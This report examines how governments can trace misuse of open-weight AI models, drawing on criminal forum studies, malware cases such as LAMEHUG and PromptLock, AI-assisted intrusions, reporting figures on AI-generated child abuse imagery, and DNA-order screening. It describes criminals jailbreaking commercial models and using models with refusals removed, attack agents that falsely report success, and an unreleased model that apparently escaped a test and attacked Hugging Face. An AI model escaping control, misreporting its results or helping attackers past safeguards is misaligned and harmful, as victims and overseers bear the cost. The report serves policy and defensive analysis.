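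Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service on sale in 2026 that steals access to Microsoft email accounts and uses both open-weight and closed models to exploit them. A small Llama model reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picks out account numbers and payment deadlines. A larger Llama model then drafts a fraudulent payment request in the victim's style. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini only translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read them. Check Point Research thinks the makers deliberately kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because it monitors use more closely. However, the makers ran the Llama models through Groq, an inference provider unrelated to Grok, instead of hosting them themselves, so Groq could have seen the requests.

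| Tool | Model underneath | Is it evidence about open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool, 2024 | GPT-J | Yes, but its sellers thought ChatGPT was at least as good |
| One later WormGPT | Grok | No |
| Another later WormGPT | Mixtral | Yes, though perhaps on a provider's servers |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other companies' products | Very little, although the seller called it self-hosted |
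| EvilTokens | Llama, with GPT-4o-mini for translation | Yes, on an inference provider's servers |

If a service advertised on a criminal forum runs on Gemini, somebody got past Google's safeguards. Google can close the accounts, and a ban on publishing weights would not have affected the service. A service that runs on Llama through Groq does depend on published weights, but Groq can still cut it off. A service is beyond every provider's reach only when the seller runs the model on private hardware. Officials who count listings without knowing which models the services use could restrict open-weight models because of crimes committed with closed ones.

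Xanthorox seems more typical than EvilTokens. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had settled around lasting services that sell jailbroken access to commercial models. But a survey of services for sale can miss models that criminals get for free. The security company ReliaQuest reports that some criminals are shifting to uncensored open-weight models and sharing lists of uncensored models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* calls the free model WhiteRabbitNeo popular among criminals, even though its makers present it as a tool for security teams. It began as an open-source project, so criminals could get it without an underground seller.

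### Two studies of forum talk

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely, and one went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

Researchers found plenty of excitement about AI tools on criminal forums but almost no sign that the tools helped. Most posters wanted free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Interest in the tools declined from early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year, members were complaining that jailbreaks stopped working within days. Some began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models run on their own machines, where developers can't patch them, but members found those models slower and less capable, and running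 them required powerful hardware.

This is some of the best evidence that safeguards on closed models push users towards open-weight ones, and that many of those users were disappointed, at least until 2025. When the researchers extended the study to 10 July 2026, the main change was that many forum members had started using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming.

The study also tested whether a model could do the reading, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to label all 97,895 threads, which took four days. About 80 percent of the threads it marked as relevant were, but it almost always categorized them wrongly, for example on whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The threads it picked were also misleading as a sample, because they were mostly long discussions of AI coding, while random samples turned up uses that nobody had told the model to look for. An agency that automates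 its monitoring would still need people to read random posts.

Sundriyal and colleagues studied a narrower sample of nine fraud-related communities on Dread, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of these posts and comments, or 0.3 percent, mentioned AI, and 62 percent of the mentions were in the hacking community. WormGPT and four similar tools came up 109 times, or about once in every 3,400 posts and comments. The researchers searched for Llama and Ollama but grouped them with ChatGPT and other general-purpose models, so the totals can't show how much of the discussion was about open-weight models.

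### Talk of self-hosting in 2026

In early 2026, forum users of all skill levels were looking into running their own models to avoid bans and keep their requests private, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). They estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and warned one another that the models "hallucinate a lot". One established seller of hacking tools had concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive".

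These complaints are partly about old models. Forum users were installing models such as WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, which both date from 2023. Much better open-weight models were available by early 2026, though the best needed far more expensive hardware.

By July criminals were talking more about self-hosting models, but most who had tried it had gone back to commercial services, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). The report's best evidence is the communications of the Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims. The group preferred Chinese services such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because they refuse fewer requests. Members discussed running a local model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how.

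One member did recommend a setup running on "Qwen 3.5 with all barriers removed". That sounds like a modified copy of an open-weight model on someone else's server, although the member could have described an effectively jailbroken model the same way. If it was a modified copy, the group benefited from published weights without hosting anything, and a survey limited to self-hosting would not have counted this use.

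Flashpoint reached a very different conclusion about the same six months. It counted over 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI and reported that criminals now run modified models on their own machines, so they have less need to ask for help in public. The count alone is weak evidence because Flashpoint also describes heavy spamming on these channels, and every repeat of an advertisement adds to the total. Its explanation that criminals have moved to their own machines is harder to dismiss. If it is right, forums would become quieter whether criminals succeeded in running their own models or failed and gave up.

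Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles peaked early and then declined steadily, apparently because the methods had started to work. But discussion of self-hosting was still growing in 2026, and it was full of complaints. The Gentlemen described the same difficulties when talking among themselves, where they had nothing to sell one another. Check Point Research's account is therefore more convincing for the first half of 2026. It may not hold for the second half, because Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after these studies had collected their data, and GLM-5.3 came later still.

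### Who posts, and who profits from alarm

Sellers exaggerate, and many cheat their buyers. Rapid7 describes many of the criminal AI services on sale in 2026 as short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked rise that year in fake offers of access to Claude. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists tools that sellers market as AI-powered, but notes that Sophos researchers had not confirmed what any of them could do.

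Leaks measure demand more reliably than advertisements do. A breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers, according to Check Point Research. This is firm evidence that people will pay for an unrestricted model, but some customers probably bought it out of curiosity or for research, and a payment does not show that the tool helped anyone commit a crime.

Forum posters are also unrepresentative of the people governments worry about most. State hackers can ask colleagues for help and have strong reasons to keep quiet. A lone attacker interested in a pathogen would find little help on a fraud forum. Even among ordinary criminals, the skilled ones post less. Check Point Research at first thought a whole team had built VoidLink, an advanced attack framework. It then found, from files the developer had left exposed, that one person had built it in under a week with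 a commercial AI coding tool.

Security companies have better access to closed groups than most academics, but they sell protection against the threats they describe. Flashpoint, for example, uses the same page to advise companies that they need the kind of intelligence it sells. Hughes and colleagues think vendors have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and their advice to policymakers is "don't panic". Check Point Research's finding that self-hosting mostly disappoints criminals deserves extra weight because it runs against that incentive.

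### What a change could reveal early

Forum talk may still give governments some warning. On Dread, the hacking community mentioned AI long before the communities focused on attacking banks and laundering money. The banking community first mentioned it 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest using such delays to estimate how long defenders have to prepare.

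Each delay depends on a single post, so the delays are weaker evidence than the banking community's low rate of AI mentions. If its members had mentioned AI as often as everyone else in the sample, they would have done so about 19 times instead of three. But people who rob bank accounts may use AI without discussing it.

The content of posts about open-weight models would be a better signal than the number of posts. People now mostly ask how to install a model and complain about what it produces. If they began sharing detailed guides to one named model, including the hardware and settings that work, that would suggest self-hosting had become practical. Hughes and colleagues expect any real advance to create a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found no such trade in AI for running botnets or cashing out stolen money.

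The same researchers propose measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what sellers charge for output that mainstream models refuse to produce. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person. If such prices collapsed soon after the release of a new open-weight model, while jailbreaks for closed models stayed scarce, the new model would be the most likely cause. Investigators would need to make test purchases to confirm this, because sellers also cut prices to get rid of stolen accounts.

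## Malware samples and intrusion investigations

Malware has to work, so it can be more reliable evidence than forum posts, where criminals can exaggerate. A program that calls a model while it runs must contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it, and an investigator with a copy of the program can read both. But attackers often use a model elsewhere to write code or choose commands, which leaves only the results on the victim's machines.

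### Ways to identify a model

The table ranks the evidence by how well it identifies a model, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files and logs from the machine that ran the model | Which model ran and what the attacker asked it | Investigators rarely get the machine |
| Settings and saved sessions on the attacker's other machines | Which models the attacker had set up | A relay may pass requests to a different model |
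| A model's name in the malware | Which model the malware requests | Nobody may have used the malware in an attack |
| A key for an inference service | Which provider may have records | Attackers often use stolen keys |
| A prompt in the malware | That the malware relies on a model, and for what | The same prompt would work with many models |
| The style of the code or the pace of the commands | That a model probably helped | Many models write and work alike |

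SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes a search through a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for analysis. The search was for keys, the password-like codes that programs send to an inference service with each request. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and many probably came from developers who had left a key in their software by mistake.

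SentinelLABS had more success searching for prompts and using a model to classify each one as malicious or benign. This method is also better suited to self-hosted models, because a program that uses Ollama on the attacker's own server needs a prompt but no API key.

Some malware uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer instead of supplying its own model. Google found that QUIETVAULT, which steals programmers' passwords, uses such tools to look for more secrets. The model involved therefore depends on which AI tools the victim has installed.

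### LAMEHUG

Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that on 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, discovered emails to government bodies with an attachment disguised as a ministry document. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, a program that steals files. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA found that LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's hosted service.

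Google, which calls the LAMEHUG malware PROMPTSTEAL, published two of the prompts that the malware sends to a language model. LAMEHUG used one to get Windows commands that list the computer's hardware, running programs and network details, and the other to get commands that copy office documents and PDFs into one folder. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers, while the victim saw what looked like an image generator. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

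Here the model's name was in the code, and real targets had received the program. Hugging Face could also have seen when the requests arrived and from which internet addresses. Its account records would have been less useful. SentinelLABS found 284 different Hugging Face keys in the samples, all from a leak dating back to 2023, so the accounts probably belonged to people unconnected to the attack. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that another security company, Splunk, reported no keys in the program. SentinelLABS and Splunk may have examined different versions, since Google saw the attackers repeatedly change the program.

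It is less clear what the attackers gained from the model. Any Windows administrator could write the commands it produced, and the attackers could have put them straight into the program. Having a model write them afresh each time may have helped LAMEHUG get past security software that looks for known code, but it made the program dependent on Hugging Face, which could have stopped it by cancelling the keys. Although LAMEHUG is good evidence that hackers used an open-weight model against a government, it does little to show that publishing the model made them more dangerous.

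### PromptLock

PromptLock's code also named its model, and investigators identified the model correctly, but there was no attack. Samples appeared on VirusTotal on 25 August 2025, and the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, run through Ollama, to write scripts that could search, steal and encrypt files.

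Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it to show that a model could carry out a whole attack. iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* had reported from the start that ESET saw several signs of a proof of concept or unfinished work. The news still spread quickly, and by 28 August ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, was describing the discovery in *PromptLock* (2025).

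A sample on VirusTotal proves only that somebody wrote a program. Officials need evidence of a target, such as the emails in the LAMEHUG case, before counting it as an attack. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had deployed or sold MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's closed GPT-4 to write ransomware on request, and could not tell whether its author was a criminal or a security tester. MalTerminal relies on a web address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so it is probably older than both LAMEHUG and PromptLock.

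PromptLock is still useful as a preview of the evidence a criminal attack might leave. If a criminal ran similar malware with gpt-oss-20b on a private server, investigators could learn the model's name from the malware, but they couldn't request logs from a model provider.

### The zero-day of May 2026

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular tool for administering computers over the web, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

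Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code was full of tutorial-style explanatory comments and had neat help menus and a made-up severity score that looked official. Criminals have little reason to explain the code of an exploit they want to keep secret, so the style is good evidence that a model wrote it.

The evidence that a model also found the flaw is weaker, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the rest. Google points out that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, a kind of mistake that leading models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools tend to miss. But human experts find such mistakes too.

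Google did not believe the criminals had used its Gemini model, and it did not name another. The code's style is unlikely to show which model wrote it, because models are trained on much of the same public code. If Chinese developers have also trained their models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, those models' code will look even more like Claude's. An attacker can also have the comments removed from the code. The case is important evidence about AI and hacking, but it can't be counted for or against open-weight models unless the model is identified.

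### Open-weight models in the intrusions of 2026

The best-documented break-ins of 2026 involving open-weight models became known because the attacker had left five servers open to the internet. The security company Hunt.io describes what it found on them in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The attacker had broken into systems of the Fengtai District government in China, copied 822 staff account records and taken a report containing patients' medical information. The attacker also had full control of the database behind a university's campus cards.

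One server held SecFlow, a system that divides an attack among several AI agents. Its settings listed five model connections, one for Claude, one for Qwen and three for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Qwen connection and one of the DeepSeek connections went directly to the developers' services, so Alibaba and DeepSeek may have records of the requests. The other three went through the operator's private relay. A relay can send a request marked "DeepSeek" to a privately run copy or to a different model, and the settings don't show where these requests went.

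The settings are strong evidence that this operator worked with open-weight models, but they don't show which model did what, and the files from the Fengtai break-in were on a different server. Hunt.io concluded that SecFlow made the campaign faster and broader, while the break-ins depended on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. The agents also wasted effort when one reported a success without evidence and others kept building on that claim even as more than 27 follow-up tests failed.

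The security company Sysdig observed a self-hosted model in use more closely, although the case had no victim. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how somebody in India connected an automated hacking tool to an exposed Ollama server on 12 June 2026. Sysdig could observe the server, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the company could reconstruct each stage, from identifying a target's software to extracting passwords from stolen files.

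The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight: a 70-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed, and three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The others were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server cannot run. The operator had apparently redirected a tool built for paid services to a free server. A model's name in a log therefore shows which model was requested, which may differ from the one that responded.

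Every target was a practice system on a private network. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, but using the server without permission was illegal either way. Between March and May, three other operators connected hacking tools to decoy servers run by Zenity Labs.

Other attackers spread their requests over several models. CLOSEDQUORUM, malware described in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before selecting its next step. It can keep running if one of them is unavailable, so even a correct list of the models it uses would not show that the attack depended on any one of them.

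None of these investigators recovered an open-weight model from an attacker's hardware. There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2026 of anyone doing so after a real break-in. Investigators rarely gain access to an attacker's own computer, so the absence of such cases is only slight evidence that attacks using open-weight models are uncommon.

### Why victims rarely know the model

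A ransomware attack on British schools shows how little a victim's records can reveal. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes the security company Bitdefender's investigation. At one point the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and switched to a different tool 47 seconds after that. Over nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change, while moving on to a new task took minutes. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction.

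Bitdefender believes a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The schools' computers had recorded the commands, but a command looks the same whether Qwen, Claude or a person wrote it. Without access to the attacker's machine, Bitdefender could not tell which model this was, whether it ran locally, or whether a person was copying commands between the model and a school's network.

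More detailed logs don't necessarily identify the model behind an attack. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company recorded more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Yet Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the model was still unknown. Five days later, OpenAI identified it as an unreleased model of its own that had escaped from a test, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

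Published investigations also undercount self-hosted models, because only the attacker knows that one was used, whereas the developer of a closed model could disclose the misuse.

### Who holds the findings

The evidence from a single attack is usually spread among several organisations. The victim and the incident responders it hires have the logs, and their contracts often keep the details confidential. Antivirus companies have samples of the malware, and an inference provider may have the prompts. If police seize a server, they may have the only copy of the attacker's files. Google is unusual in having several of these kinds of evidence, because it runs Gemini and owns VirusTotal and the incident-response company Mandiant.

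Governments learn fastest when their own response team investigates, as CERT-UA did with LAMEHUG. Otherwise they depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. Hunt.io sent its findings to the national response teams of the affected places, marked to limit further sharing, and did not publish them until 3 September 2026. Those teams could warn victims before the attacker learned of the investigation. Governments elsewhere had to wait for the public report to learn how attackers use DeepSeek V4 Pro.

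Security companies get much more attention for reporting the first attack of its kind than the fiftieth, so their public reports favour novel cases. ESET, for example, announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and Sysdig later announced the first ransomware attack that a model had run from start to finish. Like reports from AI companies, these reports don't show how common such attacks are.

Later reports can also drop the caveats from earlier findings. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that LAMEHUG came from APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the program to APT28 without that qualification. Google had named the same group by then, which may justify the firmer wording, but someone who read only the entry could not tell how sure CERT-UA had been. The entry does record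 that LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL are the same program. An official who collected the original reports without knowing this would count one piece of malware twice.

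## Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

Governments have better records of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery than of any other misuse of open-weight models, although the records seldom show which model made an image. The images are themselves illegal in most cases, and anyone who comes across a copy can report it. Offenders also share them, and hotlines and online platforms have been looking for such material since the 1990s. By contrast, a ransomware victim may never learn whether the attacker used a model.

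### From platform to police

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit set up by Congress, runs it. Its staff review the reports, try to work out where the offence happened, and pass them to the police force best placed to act. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 21.3 million reports arrived that year, and 77 percent concerned users outside the United States. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters.

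A report is most useful when the company includes the images, details of the user and a possible location. More than 10 percent of the companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. For some companies, including Amazon's AI division and xAI, this was true of over half their reports, though NCMEC saw both improve in early 2026.

Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), also searches for material itself. Its analysts assess each image against UK law and add hashes of the illegal ones to a list, which lets companies recognise further copies. Neither organisation needs to know which model made an image in order to have it removed.

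### The IWF's figures

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). That is nearly 40 percent more than the 4,586 it found in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 images and videos leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, so offenders may have switched from making images to making videos.

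The totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, as the IWF acknowledges. One large collection on a single site can change a year's figure.

AI-generated material made up 1 percent of the 449,298 illegal images and about 5 percent of the 63,682 illegal videos that the IWF found in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These shares are probably too low. Analysts used to recognise AI images by their polished look, but by 2025 many were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. They may count a generated image of a child they don't know as a photograph, and this error will become more common as the models improve.

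Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving images that the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

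### What an "AI-related" report counts

The American figures, from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, are 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Most of the 2025 reports do not concern AI-generated images.

A company filling in the CyberTipline form can tick a box labelled "Generative AI", which, according to the technical instructions, marks content believed to be AI-generated. Companies have also ticked it for other things, such as typed requests for abuse images or real photographs found in a model's training data. When NCMEC released figures for the first half of 2025, the *New York Times* described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the form, suspected that the figures were not a count of such images.

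Bloomberg found in January 2026 that Amazon had sent most of the reports after scanning data it had collected to train its models. The Star carried the story as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The scan compared the data with a database of known abuse images of real children, and Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It also couldn't say where the files came from, so police could do nothing with the reports.

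Most of the files were not abuse material. Amazon had set its software to flag even weak matches. When its staff later checked the 1,098,047 reports from training data, they confirmed 4,376, or 0.4 percent, and Amazon withdrew the rest.

NCMEC has since separated Amazon's reports from the others and broken down most of the rest. The table shows how much the 2025 figure falls as the definition narrows.

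| What the figure includes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every report with a link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's training data | about 400,000 |
| Users who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse images | 182,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed them, leaving out attempts and altered files | 7,000 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from 145,000 reports in which users applied AI to an existing abuse file, or altered one, without a text prompt. NCMEC's description is too vague to show what these users did. In another 133,000 reports, which are not counted in the 182,000, the reporting company did not explain how AI was involved. About 70,000 more fit none of the published categories.

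There was still some increase. Pfefferkorn wrote in January, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". The later breakdown makes that doubtful, unless most of the 145,000 unclear reports turn out to be something else. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were in that year's 67,000, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold, from some 36,000 to 400,000. Some of that increase will come from companies looking harder.

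The box on the form also misses cases. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent reports labelled just over 11,000. NCMEC is rebuilding its reporting system to collect more detail, but it told Pfefferkorn that companies will still decide how much to provide.

Even a perfect reporting form would cover self-hosted models poorly, because an image made on a home computer enters the figures only after someone shares it. The 182,000 reports are therefore mainly evidence about online services, some of which may run open-weight models without disclosing it.

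### How investigators found the model

To learn which model made an image, investigators usually need the computer it was made on. The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, shows how they can obtain it. He has been charged but not convicted, and the account below comes from the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024).

In October 2023 Instagram detected that an account had sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a 15-year-old. It reported the account to NCMEC, which alerted police in Wisconsin. The police used a warrant to obtain the account's messages, in which the user said he had made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights. Instagram's records led the police to Anderegg's home internet connection. In February 2024 they searched the house and seized a laptop.

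The laptop held Stable Diffusion, a program for running it, and add-ons from other users that made it better at generating sexual images. It also held the prompts and more than 13,000 generated images. Prosecutors say at least hundreds of these were sexual images of children. Very few cases of any kind document so many steps, from possessing the model to modifying it and generating the images.

Prosecutors wrote that Anderegg "was only caught because" Instagram noticed messages he had sent on one day. If he had sent no messages, or if Instagram had been unable to read them because they were encrypted, the police would probably have learned nothing. The prosecutors were arguing for his detention, so they had reason to stress how easily he could reoffend in secret. But nothing in the case suggests that anyone noticed the model running on his laptop.

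In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one of the four charges, possession. The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), holds that Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home if it depicts no real child, and the government conceded that these images did not. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain. England and Wales prohibit possession of such images, so a difference from the United States in the number of possession cases may reflect the laws more than how often people use the models.

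### Offenders' conversations and shared add-ons

The IWF also reads what offenders write to one another. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) quotes an offender who was surprised at "just how uncensored" the technology was and looked forward to editing and fine-tuning it. Such fine-tuning suggests an open-weight model, since a commercial service could refuse the training data.

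IWF analysts say that several open-source video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders. The timing fits the jump from 13 videos to 3,443. However, the IWF does not record which tools offenders use, so the only evidence for the link is its analysts' impressions. The link is still plausible because no filter or account ban stops these requests on a downloaded copy. Publishing the weights has probably added to this harm, although nobody can say by how much.

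Add-ons leave better traces. The most common kind, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small file that adjusts some of a model's weights. People can train one on a home computer with a few pictures and share it separately from the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 35,000 LoRAs and similar variants on public hosting platforms, all capable of producing intimate images of particular people without their consent. That count covers adults as well as children.

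Add-on files can contain evidence about their makers. Training software often records its settings in the file, and one group of researchers found that these settings differed between sexually explicit add-ons and others. The same group can identify add-ons specialised for child abuse imagery without generating a picture, by running random noise through the model with the add-on attached and examining the pattern of internal activity. A hosting platform could screen uploads this way, but the method needs further testing against people who try to evade it.

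### Predicting misuse and tracing images

Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, list the technical questions that make it hard to apply British and American law to these models. One is how a regulator can find out how widely offenders use a particular open-weight model. The regulator can look at download counts, the models that uploaders name as parents, sample images and the payment channels of "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. These signals have the same gaps as other hosting records, and nobody has established which of them predict harmful use.

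Tracing an image to the model that made it may be hard, because offenders rarely say which model they used. Some developers add watermarks, but studies disagree about whether fine-tuning removes them. A surviving watermark would be most useful on a seized device, where it could help police tell whether the owner made an image or downloaded it. It would not help police find an image that never left the owner's computer unless they already had a reason to search it.

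Prosecutors may struggle to show that a seized model is illegal under Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which prohibits making, possessing or distributing an AI tool intended to produce child abuse imagery. They must prove the intention, and showing that the tool can produce such imagery is not enough, because many general image models can. An offender may also combine an ordinary model with an add-on that depicts one person, neither of which is an abuse generator by itself. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions showing how courts would treat such cases.

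### Permission to test

Governments have many records of harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery but few detailed tests of which models can produce it, because a researcher who generates it to test a model is usually committing a crime. Evaluators have had to test models on legal substitutes and guess how well the results apply to abuse imagery. The reverse is true of cyberattacks, where governments have detailed tests of what models can do but few records of harm.

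Section 111 of the British act is meant to solve this. It allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images of adults. As of November 2026, the section was law but not yet in operation. The United States has no equivalent. The IWF has welcomed the British provision and expects bodies like itself to do the testing, but it notes that developers have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

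Authorised testers could test each major image and video model on the day its weights are released, and again with popular add-ons. The government could then compare the results with what the IWF finds in the following months. A rise in a certain type of video soon after the release of a model that can make it would be much better evidence than the analysts' present impressions.

### How far the case carries over

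Offenders have downloaded an open-weight model, modified it, shared the modifications and used it to make child sexual abuse imagery, all within months of its release. This is relevant to other risks, but the hardware and demand differ. The models these offenders use can run on a laptop, whereas the open-weight models that are best at hacking need far more expensive hardware. Police already knew of many people who wanted abuse imagery, but the IWF's records don't show how many people want to make a pathogen.

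Other risks are less likely to produce records like these. Anyone who finds an abuse image can recognise it as illegal, and the image can circulate for years. Malware is the closest equivalent, but many attacks leave no such file. A fraudulent invoice looks like a real one. In biology, the output may be advice that only the user sees, and any later trace, such as an order for materials, would not contain that advice.

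Offenders who trade images also risk being caught in ways that a careful hacker or poisoner would not. Police learned of Anderegg because he sent pictures to a stranger. If even these offenders mostly stay hidden until they share something, the lack of known cases in biology is weak evidence that no one is misusing an open-weight model in that field.

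## Records kept by DNA suppliers and financial institutions

Offenders who never show anyone a model's output may still have to buy something or move money. Building a virus from its genetic sequence usually requires DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. A fraudster needs an account to receive the victim's payment. The supplier or bank keeps records whether the person used Kimi K3, a closed model or no AI, so a government can learn of an attempt even if the model ran on an unmonitored laptop.

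Such records are only indirect evidence about open-weight models, because the supplier sees an order but not the conversation that led to it. They also miss anyone who gives up before ordering. But they matter a great deal in biology, where there is little other evidence of actual misuse. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls DNA synthesis a critical point of control because it turns a digital design into physical material.

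### How a supplier checks an order

A customer sends the supplier a sequence of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the building block of DNA. Software compares it with known sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 such stretches, because each starts one letter after the last.

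A match is rarely a sign of crime, because vaccine developers and makers of diagnostic tests order pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The supplier therefore also checks the customer, including whether the person works for the institution named on the order and whether that institution is legitimate. An order for a virus fragment will probably go through if it comes from a known vaccine laboratory, but it should prompt questions if the customer has no institution.

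Under the 2024 framework, suppliers could choose their own screening software, so two companies might judge the same order differently. Any method that looks for resemblance can also miss deliberately altered sequences. Guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), recommended ways to catch sequences designed to get round the lists. AI tools for designing proteins and DNA make this problem more pressing, but many of them are specialised biological models, not the chatbots that the novice trials tested.

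### What happens to a flagged order

The White House replaced the 2024 DNA screening framework on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how the new system will handle orders. A supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. The screener reports any order it flags directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier investigates the customer and reports any concern it cannot resolve. NIST still has to set the deadlines for these reports, so it is unclear how quickly the FBI will learn of a flagged order.

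DNA suppliers must keep records of their screening and their dealings with customers for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. If police seized a computer in 2033 and found a model's advice about a pathogen on it, they could still look up what the owner had ordered in 2028. Only the two records together would connect the model to an attempt.

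It is hard to say how often DNA suppliers flag orders today. One company's rate would be a poor estimate for the industry because it depends on the company's software, customers and definition of a flag. The US government could have a consistent national rate for the first time once verified screeners apply common standards and report to the same authorities, but it would also need to collect the total number of orders.

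### Who has to screen

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
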